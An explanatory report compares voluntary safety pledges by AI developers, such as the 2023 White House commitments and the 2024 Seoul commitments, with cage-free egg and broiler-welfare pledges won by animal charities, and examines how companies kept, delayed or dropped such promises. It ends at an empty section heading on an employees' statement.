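# Corporate Safety Pledges by AI Developers: How They Are Won, Kept, Evaded and Broken

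## What a corporate safety pledge is and which ones AI developers have made

A corporate safety pledge is a public promise by a company about its future conduct that no law required it to make. Food companies have promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and soy traders have promised not to buy beans grown on newly cleared Amazon forest. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) began making such pledges to governments in 2023, when chatbots such as ChatGPT were widely used and few laws dealt with the models behind them. They have promised to test models for dangerous abilities, to protect them from theft and, in the extreme case, not to build them. Most of the attention falls on frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which train models at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

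A pledge is weaker than a contract because it usually gives nobody outside the company a right to what the company promised. A customer can sue over a service they paid for and did not get, but a citizen who reads that a company will test its models usually cannot sue if it fails to do so. A law binds every company of the kind it describes, whether or not the company agrees, and a state enforces it. A pledge is more specific than a statement of values, which is so general that nobody could later show that the company had failed to act on it. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text of the first large set of AI pledges, contains both. Its first page says that companies have a duty to "do right by the public". Further on, the companies promise to publish a report on every significant new model within the pledge's scope, and anyone can check whether the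 report exists.

Some arrangements are hard to classify as pledges. Companies choose whether to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but signing helps them show that they comply with a law. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has made agreements with individual developers to test their models. It has since renegotiated the early ones, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. People often count these agreements among the industry's voluntary measures, but they look more like contracts than promises to the public because the two parties can renegotiate them.

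### Seven questions about any pledge

A full description of a pledge includes who made it, to whom, what they promised to do, the deadline, any conditions, who checks compliance, and the consequences of breaking it. Two of the promises that seven US companies made to the White House in July 2023 show how much one of these details can matter.

In the fourth promise, the companies agreed to offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who report weaknesses in their AI systems, or to add those systems to their existing "bug bounty" programs, which pay people for finding security flaws. In the seventh, they "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children.

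The answers to six of the questions are the same for both promises. The same companies made them, to President Biden's administration and, since the text was public, to everyone else. The companies were to start immediately, with no deadline for finishing. The only condition was that they intended to keep the promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Nobody was assigned to check whether they did. Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that some of the promises involved outside oversight, but without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. A breach carried no penalty, though it might embarrass a company.

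Some of the promises are easier to check than others. An outsider can quickly find out whether a company runs a bounty program that covers its AI systems, but not whether it "empowers" a team. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the companies that had made the pledge by breaking its eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. Because they kept close to the original wording, one question was whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams. They recommend that future pledges specify both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. But a company can meet even a precise promise without doing much. It could satisfy the fourth promise, for example, by offering a token prize that no serious researcher would pursue.

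Later pledges have also rarely included penalties. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, and President Trump described it as "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### Promising alone, together or on condition

A unilateral pledge is a promise to act regardless of what other companies do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was largely unilateral at first. A conditional pledge is a promise to act only if specified other companies do the same, as when a developer offers to delay training its next model if its two closest rivals delay theirs. A joint pledge is made by several companies together in the same words, and it need not be conditional. Sixteen companies signed a single text at Seoul in May 2024, and no company's promise depended on whether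 the others kept theirs.

A pledge's coverage is the share of companies, models, activities and risks it applies to, and it can be narrow even when the list of signatories is impressive. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Indian developers joined the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments in February 2026, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. They promised to publish anonymized statistics on how people use their systems and to improve testing in underrepresented languages and cultural settings. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained that delegates had talked urgently in the corridors about child safety, national security and loss of control, but none of this had reached the official outcome (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

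Defection means failing to do what one pledged, whether by open withdrawal, quiet breach, delay or rewriting the pledge. A developer defects by rewriting if, for example, it promises to hold back any model above a certain level of danger, then raises that level once its own model reaches it. A free rider is a company that benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. If one developer spends three months adding safeguards to a model, a rival can release a comparable model immediately and take the customers.

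### The White House promises of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of pledges in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on 12 September. The White House described their promises as a "bridge to government action" while it prepared an executive order and sought legislation. In July 2024, it announced Apple as the sixteenth signatory alongside a progress report on the order. President Trump later rescinded the order, but nobody undid the pledges.

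The companies promised to do eight things:

1. Have staff and outside experts attack their models in search of dangerous behavior, a practice known as red-teaming, for every major public release. The risks to examine include help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical equipment, models that copy themselves, and bias.
2. Share information with governments and one another about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and set up or join a forum for the purpose.
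3. Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal insiders. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them can run the model.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses.
5. Develop watermarks or other means by which users can recognize AI-generated sound and images.
6. Publish reports on new models, with their capabilities, limitations, safety tests and effects on society.
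7. Give priority to research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

An AI company might well have done the last item anyway, for profit. The same may be true of others on the list, but readers can't tell from the text because it doesn't include what each company was already doing. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories should report six months later on what they did for each promise, so that the public can tell whether the pledge changed anything.

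The July promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, and the text named GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of released models. This excluded the chatbots people were using that summer, as well as every later model from a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders. Wang and colleagues recount that in September the White House changed the point of comparison to the most advanced model the signatory itself had produced. The change covered a smaller developer's next flagship model, but still excluded a cheaper or weaker model that a company released alongside its flagship.

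The second round also brought in companies for which some of the promises made little sense. Wang and colleagues think, for example, that a promise to secure model weights is inappropriate for signatories that largely do not develop models. They consider the main flaw to be the lack of any mechanism to monitor what companies did or inform the public about it. They had to rely on the companies' own publications, in which they found evidence for 53 percent of their criteria on average.

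### The Seoul promises of 2024

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, drew attention to Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates.

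These companies adopted the eight White House promises almost item by item, as "current best practices". The new requirement was that each company produce a safety framework, its own published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Frameworks usually center on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model at which the developer promises stronger safeguards.

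Signatories had to publish their frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Some had little left to do. When OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, Anna Makanju, welcomed the pledge, she pointed to the Preparedness Framework that the company had adopted the year before. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI first appeared on the British government's list of signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before their frameworks were due (MLex, 2025).

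AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a public archive of AI policy documents, lists the companies' other commitments. They agreed to assess risks before deploying a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, explain how they chose those thresholds, and set out in advance what they would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could keep the risk below a threshold, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

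This last promise is far stronger than anything in the White House list, but its strength depends on the company, which sets its own thresholds and judges whether the remaining risk is below them. Governments and other "trusted actors" may contribute to the thresholds, but they have no veto. The signatories also kept the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided that they explained why in public. A developer that weakens its framework and gives its reasons can therefore say that it has stayed within the terms, which makes it hard to establish that it broke its pledge by rewriting the framework.

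The promises about models are narrow here too, covering only general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A signatory with less advanced models could argue that the promises don't yet apply to its models.

As in 2023, nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept their pledge, and the two host governments set up no monitoring body and no penalty. The companies promised to be open about how they carried out the pledge, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. They also promised to explain how outsiders, "if at all", take part in assessing their models and their adherence to their frameworks, so a company that involved no outsiders could keep that promise by saying so. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list that METR, a nonprofit evaluator of AI models, compiles on its own initiative,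 shows which signatories have published a framework.

### The main pledges by date

The AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, between the White House and Seoul pledges. Six companies published their safety policies shortly before it, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. At the summit, four major developers agreed to let outsiders test their models before deployment, as Computer Weekly reported in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The latest entry in the table is the 2026 accord. The table takes its terms from Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

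| Date | Pledge | Companies | What they promised | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House Voluntary AI Commitments | Seven US developers | Eight promises on testing, security and public trust | White House |
| September 2023 | The same, second round | Eight more companies | The same eight, with a changed scope | White House |
| September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards as models grow more dangerous | METR |
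| October 2023 | Safety policies for Bletchley | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Company policies on frontier safety | UK government |
| November 2023 | Bletchley testing agreement | Four major developers | Access for testing before deployment | Computer Weekly |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | 16 companies | A safety framework by February 2025; no model with intolerable risk | UK government |
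| July 2024 | White House Voluntary AI Commitments | Apple | The same eight promises | White House |
| August 2024 | US government testing agreements | Anthropic, OpenAI | Cooperation on research and testing | MeriTalk |
| February 2025 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia | The same as the first 16 | MLex |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | Leading global and Indian developers | Usage statistics; testing in more languages | Nolan |
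| May 2026 | US government testing agreements | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Security testing of models | MeriTalk |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, internal and external audits, board oversight | Mascellino |

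## How animal welfare campaigns won pledges from food companies, and what followed

AI developers made their main promises of 2023 and 2024 at the request of governments, whereas food companies more often made theirs because animal charities asked and threatened trouble for any company that refused. The best-documented case is the campaign against battery cages, wire enclosures too small for a hen to spread her wings. Bollard (2017), in *Why Are US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?*, counted more than 200 US companies that had promised since early 2015 to stop buying eggs from caged hens, including all 25 of the largest grocers. Lewis Bollard managed the farm animal program at Open Philanthropy, the campaigns' main funder, so someone with a stake in the campaigns is the source of much of the inside account. Most of the promises fell due by the end of 2025, so it is possible to see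 whether companies kept them.

### From a request to a pledge

Campaigners chose a sector first and then a company within it. They began with foodservice companies, which run canteens for universities, hospitals and offices. Fast-food chains came next, then food manufacturers, and finally grocers.

Campaigners asked companies for only one thing, which was to buy only cage-free eggs by a stated year. Several charities had previously made different requests, but most of the large groups now agreed on this one. The request was modest, since cage-free hens can spread their wings and perch but usually live in crowded barns. Some activists told the Washington Post that anything short of ending factory farming betrayed hens (Brulliard, 2016, *How eggs became a victory for the animal welfare movement*).

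Before going public, the campaigners tried to meet the company and describe the campaign they planned. Many companies agreed once they had seen the plan, according to Bollard. Those that refused faced petitions, protests outside their restaurants, videos of hens in their supply chains and advertisements around their headquarters. In the hardest cases, Brad Pitt or Ryan Gosling wrote to the company. Campaigners also bought shares so they could file shareholder resolutions.

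The Humane League, a charity, led a campaign to get Sodexo, one of the world's largest foodservice companies, to stop using eggs from caged hens. Students asked their universities to end dining contracts with companies that used these eggs, and hundreds of thousands of people signed online petitions (Sustainable Brands, *Humane League Campaigns Prompt Sweeping Improvements to Animal Welfare in Food Industry*). In February 2015 Sodexo promised to use only cage-free eggs in the United States and Canada by 2020. The Humane League (2016) described its methods as "aggressive".

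Campaigners then took each signed pledge to the company's competitors, and they used the same approach abroad. In France, talks with the supermarket chain Carrefour stalled in 2016 because the two sides couldn't agree on a deadline, but Carrefour gave in a few months later. Open Philanthropy's *How the Open Wing Alliance has helped free hundreds of millions* explains that the campaigners had picked Carrefour hoping other large French companies would follow.

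### Why so many companies signed in 2015 and 2016

The Humane Society of the United States had been asking companies to give up eggs from caged hens since about 2005, with a few early successes. In 2011 it made a deal with United Egg Producers, the industry's trade association, to lobby Congress together for a law requiring larger cages. Congress refused, the deal collapsed in 2014, and by the end of that year the charities had turned back to companies. The timing helped them, because on 1 January 2015 California began to require that all eggs sold in the state come from hens with room to turn around and flap their wings, and several undercover films from egg farms reached a national audience.

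Aramark, Sodexo and Compass Group, the country's three largest foodservice companies, all made pledges within a few months. Fortune (2015) put their combined purchases at more than a billion eggs. McDonald's, the country's largest egg buyer, followed in September. KQED's *The Year in Eggs* (2015) said its announcement "seemed to really set off a domino effect". Open Philanthropy's $3 million in grants allowed four charities to run more campaigns at once from the start of 2016. Safeway, Kroger, Albertsons and Walmart made pledges a few months later.

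Egg-industry analysts credited the wave of pledges to consumer demand rather than the campaigns, but Brulliard noted that cage-free eggs then had less than a tenth of the market. Open Philanthropy pointed to the earlier case of Burger King, which promised to go cage-free in April 2012, just before the charities turned their attention to the narrow crates in which farmers keep pregnant sows. No other major food company made a cage-free pledge in the next two years. This suggests that a pledge from one big company isn't enough unless campaigners use it to press the others. But it is a single case, and California's law was not yet in force in 2012. Bollard thought that much of the later success may have been inevitable once the first few companies had signed, in which case his foundation's money made less difference than the dates suggest.

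### When a company gives in

Economists call this kind of pressure private politics: an attempt to change a company's conduct through public opinion instead of through legislatures or courts. Baron (2003) gives the example of Greenpeace, which threatened Coca-Cola with international media attention until the company agreed to stop using HFCs, a group of greenhouse gases, in its refrigerators. Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, turned the idea into a formal model. A campaigner makes a demand, promises a reward for meeting it and threatens harm for refusing. The company gives in if

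r + h ≥ π(x₀) − π(x_D)

The right side is the cost of the demand, which is the company's profit under its current practices, π(x₀), minus its profit if it does what the campaigner wants, π(x_D). The left side is the reward, r, plus the harm, h. Suppose that switching to cage-free eggs would cost a restaurant chain $5 million and that public praise would be worth $1 million to it. The chain should agree if it expects the campaign to cost it at least $4 million if it refuses. In practice the harm matters more than the reward, because praise from a charity rarely increases sales much.

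The model also predicts which companies campaigners will choose. In Baron and Diermeier's worked example, if the campaigner has no reward to offer, the gain from targeting a company comes to

p²γ² / 4η²β(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the company is the kind that yields to pressure, γ is the value the campaigner puts on each unit of improvement, η is what that unit costs the company, and β reflects how expensive it is for the campaigner to do harm. If the improvement costs the company twice as much, the campaigner's gain falls to a quarter. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the gain grows more than sixfold.

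Campaigners look for a company with a famous brand and sympathetic leaders, which is often not the worst offender. The Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group, chose Ford over General Motors for its climate campaign, although General Motors had opposed climate measures more strongly. Ford had one prominent brand to attack, and its chairman was thought to sympathize with environmental causes. This way of choosing targets gives otherwise cooperative companies a reason to act tough, for instance by fighting regulators, so that campaigners will go elsewhere.

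When the public doesn't know the company responsible for a harm, campaigners can target its customers. The same group wanted the timber company Boise Cascade to stop logging old forests, but few people buy anything from it directly, so the group campaigned against retailers such as Home Depot. Boise Cascade agreed to stop as it faced losing their business. The egg campaigns also targeted companies that buy eggs, since hardly anyone knows which company owns the hens. Sodexo isn't well known either, but it depended on business from universities, where campaigners could easily recruit students.

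A company that gives in has higher costs than its rivals, so it wants them to give in too. After Citigroup accepted the Rainforest Action Network's demands on lending, its chief executive offered to call Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, the next two targets, and urge them to do the same. Companies that haven't yet been targeted may also improve their practices, hoping the campaigner will pick another company. In the model, two identical companies competing to avoid being targeted improve their practices more than a campaign against one of them would have demanded.

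Baron and Diermeier's model assumes that a company changes its practices as soon as it accepts a demand, but most of the egg buyers gave themselves until 2025. Signing a pledge stopped the protests at once, while most of the cost came later, so a company could reconsider when the deadline arrived. If it thought that the campaigners had lost interest, or that breaking its promise would embarrass it less than the original campaign, it had little reason to keep the pledge.

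### What happened at the deadline

Early signs of compliance were poor. Bollard (2019), in *Will Companies Make Good on Cage-Free Pledges*, reported that Marriott and Burger King had postponed pledges due in 2015 and 2017, and that Disney and Hilton had only partly kept theirs. Some egg producers had stopped converting barns to cage-free housing because they saw too little demand. The largest US producers correctly expected that most hens would still be in cages in 2025.

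Campaigners most often quote a much more encouraging figure. By July 2025, companies worldwide had fulfilled 92 percent of the cage-free pledges due by the end of 2024, up from 89 percent a year earlier. The figure comes from the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups, and is reported in Sarfas (2025), *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*. But it leaves out every pledge due in 2025, including those of several of the largest American buyers. It also counts companies rather than eggs, so a small hotel chain has the same weight as a supermarket giant. A commenter on *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments* (2025) pointed out that this would overstate progress if the companies that fulfilled their pledges were the smaller ones. Bollard and Buckland (2025), in *Crunch time for cage-free*, counted all pledges, whether due or not, and found that over 1,400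 of some 2,700 companies had fulfilled theirs.

McDonald's, Starbucks, Amazon and Costco were among the companies that met their pledges in the United States. Walmart was the first large company to back out, saying that its customers and suppliers had not kept pace, and Kroger soon followed. Target waited to back out until it could cite bird flu and high prices. Ahold Delhaize, another supermarket group, postponed its deadline by seven years. Albertsons and Marriott kept publishing progress figures but quietly removed the promise to reach 100 percent. Subway still claimed to be on track, although it had published no progress figures for years.

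Counts of hens show how far the pledges were kept better than counts of companies do, and they don't depend on campaigners. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) estimated that the pledges made by 2017 would affect about 225 million hens, or 70 percent of the non-organic flock. On 1 July 2026 USDA (2026) put the number of non-organic cage-free hens at roughly 127 million, a little over half of what food companies had promised. The industry had still changed a great deal. Including organic hens, about 48 percent of the flock was cage-free in May 2026, according to Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics*, compared with about 13 percent a decade before.

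The charities respond to missed deadlines with new campaigns. The Humane League publishes an annual report naming companies that are behind, and the 2026 edition, *Cage-Free Eggsposé*, groups them by sector for the first time, so that each company appears beside its direct competitors. Among food manufacturers, PepsiCo, Campbell's and Hershey had finished switching to cage-free eggs, while Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods had not (Ohlemeier, 2026, *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust*). Two other groups began campaigns against Kroger in 2026. The Humane League's *Make Harris Teeter keep its word* uses television advertisements in Charlotte against Harris Teeter, a supermarket chain that Kroger owns. The main accusation is that the company broke its promise, so campaigners can quote its own words and no longer have to persuade shoppers that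 cages are wrong.

Companies that pledge early can still back out. Unilever was among the first large companies to promise cage-free eggs, years before the wave of similar pledges, but in September 2026 The Humane League's *Tell Corporate Execs* listed it among six global brands that were abandoning their commitments.

### Laws, prices and bird flu

State laws, as well as companies' pledges, moved hens out of cages. Ten states have passed cage-free laws, according to Poultry Times. Informa Markets' *Legal battles, consumer willingness to pay muddies US transition to cage-free production* describes a USDA study which found that bans on selling eggs from caged hens were due to cover nearly 25 percent of the US population by 2026. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a review of research on corporate campaigns, warns that such laws make the effect of the pledges hard to isolate.

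By a rough calculation, the law accounts for about 25 of the 48 percentage points, assuming that people everywhere eat about the same number of eggs and that sellers obey the bans. The other 23 points come from the three quarters of the population who live in places without a ban, so around 31 percent of their eggs are cage-free. That is more than double the national share a decade earlier. Pledges probably explain much of the difference, though some shoppers would have switched anyway.

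Bollard and Buckland estimate that Walmart, Kroger, Target and four other companies that missed their deadlines had reached at least 25 percent cage-free eggs, but concede that this may be mainly because seven states allow them to sell only cage-free eggs. The pledges may also have made such laws easier to pass. United Egg Producers spent $10 million fighting California's ballot measure in 2008. In 2016, after its biggest customers had pledged to stop buying eggs from caged hens, the industry did not fight a similar measure in Massachusetts.

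The higher price of cage-free eggs is a weaker excuse for missing pledges than it seems. Cage-free eggs cost US producers 19 cents more per dozen than caged eggs in 2025, but a Target store in Chicago charged $1.70 more for them. In Michigan, where stores may not sell caged eggs, Target sold cage-free eggs for $2.99, the same as its cheapest caged eggs in Chicago. Bollard and Buckland infer that supermarkets take a larger profit on cage-free eggs wherever shoppers can also buy caged ones. The store prices come from a spot check by advocates, but anyone can repeat it.

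Farmers lost 151.2 million egg-laying hens to bird flu between February 2022 and April 2026, according to The Poultry Site's *US egg prices fall sharply as flock rebuilds after HPAI losses* (2026). The losses also distorted the cage-free share of eggs, which rose even without farmers converting barns because the supply of caged eggs fell more than the supply of cage-free ones. But the number of cage-free hens kept growing as the flock recovered. It reached 146.4 million in March 2026, up 16 percent in a year, while retail egg prices fell from $5.90 to $2.50 a dozen (Agri-Pulse, 2026, *Egg prices avoid past spikes with fewer HPAI cases*). The recovery made it harder for a company that had blamed the shortage for an unmet pledge in 2025 to do so again in 2026.

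### The pledge on chicken meat

In 2017 animal charities wrote a second standard request, the Better Chicken Commitment, for broilers (chickens raised for meat). Companies that sign it agree to give the birds more space, natural light and things to peck at, and to buy only slower-growing breeds, because fast growth itself causes suffering. Companies in Britain had until 2026 to comply.

Switching to slower-growing breeds is the expensive part of meeting the standard. In one comparison, slower-growing birds took 44 days to reach slaughter instead of 39 and weighed 8 percent less. UKHospitality's *Hospitality industry launches sustainable chicken forum to drive welfare and sustainability progress* reports that a bird that meets the standard eats 770 grams more feed, and that slower-growing breeds produce 24.4 percent more greenhouse gas and need 34.5 percent more water. Those three figures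 come from a consultancy's reports for farming and poultry trade bodies. The Humane League UK argues in *THL UK's reflections on the Sustainable Chicken Forum* that the environmental case against these breeds misreads the evidence.

In February 2026, eight British restaurant businesses left the pledge together. They own or franchise 18 brands, including KFC, Nando's, Burger King, Popeyes, Pizza Hut and wagamama. On the same day they launched the Sustainable Chicken Forum, whose members promise to continue improving welfare and to report on progress. The new promise has no deadline, required breed or numerical target.

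Because the chains left together, none had to face the charities' anger alone or pay more for chicken than rivals that had dropped their pledges. Baron and Diermeier had predicted that companies facing a competition to please campaigners would act together to escape it, and gave the timber industry's own forestry standard as an example. The RSPCA, Compassion in World Farming and The Humane League UK responded with an open letter asking all eight chains to reinstate their pledges, The Grocer reported.

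The pledge had changed British farming all the same, as The Humane League UK's own figures show:

| What the pledge asks for | Britain in 2017 | Britain in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At most 30 kg of birds per square meter | About 95% of production at 38 kg | About 80% of production at 30 kg |
| Natural light and things to peck at | Absent for the vast majority | About 95% of birds |
| Slower-growing breeds | 4–5% of birds | About 10% of birds |

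The industry puts the last figure at 5 percent. By either estimate, companies made the cheaper changes and mostly avoided the expensive one. Supermarkets were responsible for much of the improvement in space, so the restaurants that left were not its main source.

The Humane League UK admits that it modelled the chicken campaign on the egg campaign and overestimated how quickly promises would lead to change. It mainly blames low public awareness. In its survey of 754 people, a large majority said chicken welfare mattered to them, but far fewer knew about fast-growing breeds. Customers who don't know about these breeds can hardly punish a restaurant for buying them.

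### What made the egg campaigns work

The egg campaigners could reach most of the industry through a few well-known companies. The four largest US food retailers increased their share of the market from 13 to 33 percent after 1990, according to Open Philanthropy's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025), and McDonald's alone buys billions of eggs a year. Each of these companies has a public image to protect, but pressure on a company's image doesn't work for every product. The animal rights group PETA won its campaigns against animal testing by cosmetics companies but lost similar ones against drug companies, whose customers can't easily switch.

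The request was also cheap for the buyer to meet, although the two sides disagreed about the cost. In 2016 advocates cited studies that put the extra production cost at 12 to 15 cents a dozen, while an industry-backed study put the increase at 36 percent. Compliance was easy to check in supermarkets, where anyone can see whether a store still sells caged eggs. It is much harder to tell what kind of egg went into a sandwich or a cake, so campaigners depend on the company's own reports. A company that stops reporting can hide how far behind it is.

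Finally, charities always had another company to target. If one company refused, a charity could win over a competitor and return with a stronger case. It could also make an example of one company to the rest. The Rainforest Action Network expected a campaign to last three to five years and cost $1 million a year, and could afford no more than three at a time. Its reputation also helped it win pledges, and the retailer Lowe's agreed to its demands before any advertisement had run. Campaigners who want pledges from frontier AI developers have only a handful of companies to target, so they have few alternatives if one refuses.

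## Who puts pressure on AI developers and what it has obtained

Protesters, legislators, employees and, to a lesser extent, customers have pressed AI developers over safety. None of them has run a campaign on the scale of the cage-free campaigns, and it is often hard to tell what they achieved, because a company that changes course after a protest may have been about to do so anyway. The pressure is more likely to have caused the change if the company acted within days, if it admitted that pressure was the reason, or if similar companies that faced no pressure did not change.

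### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing safety report

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025, saying it beat rivals on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limitations and safety tests. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out that Google had promised such reports three times: to the White House in 2023, in a G7 code of conduct later that year, and at the Seoul AI summit in 2024.

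On 2 April, Google told the two reporters that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a model card would come with the production version. But Google had already opened the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME.

Google then released the documents in pieces. On 16 April, 22 days after the release, it published a short model card with a brief section on safety and no mention of outside testers. On 28 April it added 17 pages of results, which showed significant but not yet dangerous progress in areas such as hacking. The new version mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated in May, described the company's policy of publishing one detailed technical report for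 each family of models after general release. The report for this family appeared in late June.

PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a moratorium on frontier AI, held what it called its biggest protest yet outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June. *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), published by PauseAI, shows that the group asked for much less than a moratorium. It wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, with the dates of their tests. The group reasoned that if companies could ignore their pledges while the risks were low, nobody would be able to hold them to account later.

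Other companies also fell short. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool, and by late August xAI had published none for Grok 4, which it released in July. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London.

PauseAI's volunteers emailed their representatives, and on 29 August the group published an open letter from members of the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures. The press reported 60 signatories, but PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. The signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" and repeated the protesters' three requests.

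Google replied that it was keeping its pledges and that outsiders had tested the model. It named the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and three companies: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also admitted that it gave the institute the model only after releasing it. This admission is the campaign's clearest gain, because Google had declined to answer the same question in April. Neither TIME nor *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google answered the requests for a timetable and a definition of deployment.

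It is less clear that Google broke a pledge. It had promised to publish reports on its models, but neither the White House text nor the Seoul text requires a report on the day of release. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* accuses the company of violating only the "spirit" of the Seoul promise on testing. There is a stronger case that Google broke its promise to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing models, because it left reporters' questions about this unanswered for almost five months. Some people who worry about AI risk thought the campaign had the wrong target. They believed that most of the danger comes from models that companies use internally, so a report timed to the public release comes too late.

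Google did better with its next major model. In November 2025 it released Gemini 3 Pro with a model card and safety results, and published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) the same month. In December Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as testers of its models, including Gemini 3, and announced closer work with the UK institute. The campaign may have helped, but Google also had reason to change because California had just passed a law requiring large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model from January 2026.

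The British legislators, by contrast, had no law to threaten Google with, so the most they could do was embarrass the company. Peter Kyle had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading developers to share their safety tests. But by February 2025, when he was the minister responsible, the government had reportedly delayed its plans in order to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach.

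### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

Employees can embarrass a company, and they can also withhold work it needs. In early 2018 Google's staff learned that the company was helping with Project Maven, a US Defense Department program that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. About a dozen employees resigned, and about 4,000 signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology".

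On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. Within a week Pichai published a set of AI principles that listed things Google would not build, including weapons, and surveillance tools that violate internationally accepted norms.

The employees' pressure almost certainly caused this, since Google acted within weeks and Gizmodo reported that Greene told staff the backlash had been terrible for the company. The employees still got less than they had asked for. Pichai said Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training, and other contractors, including Palantir, worked on Maven.

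Google removed the pledge from its AI principles on 4 February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The staff who had won the pledge had no formal means of defending it, and protesting had become riskier. In 2024 Google had fired about 50 workers after sit-ins over a contract with the Israeli government.

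### OpenAI's non-disparagement terms

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize it. Anyone who refused could lose the equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that spring, refused to sign although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

The day after Piper's article, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed by the terms and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within a week OpenAI was telling former employees that it had released them from the promise. Altman said the company had already begun to correct its exit paperwork, so some change may have been coming anyway. But correcting the paperwork for employees who left later would not have freed those who had already signed, and the publicity probably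 led OpenAI to release them.

US senators asked OpenAI that summer to remove any other terms it could use to punish critics, such as a power to exclude them from the private sales in which employees can turn their equity into cash. OpenAI repeated that it would not cancel vested equity but did not answer the question about sales. The answer matters for other pledges too, because outsiders often depend on current and former staff to learn whether a developer kept its promises.

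### The employees' statement and Coxon's resignation

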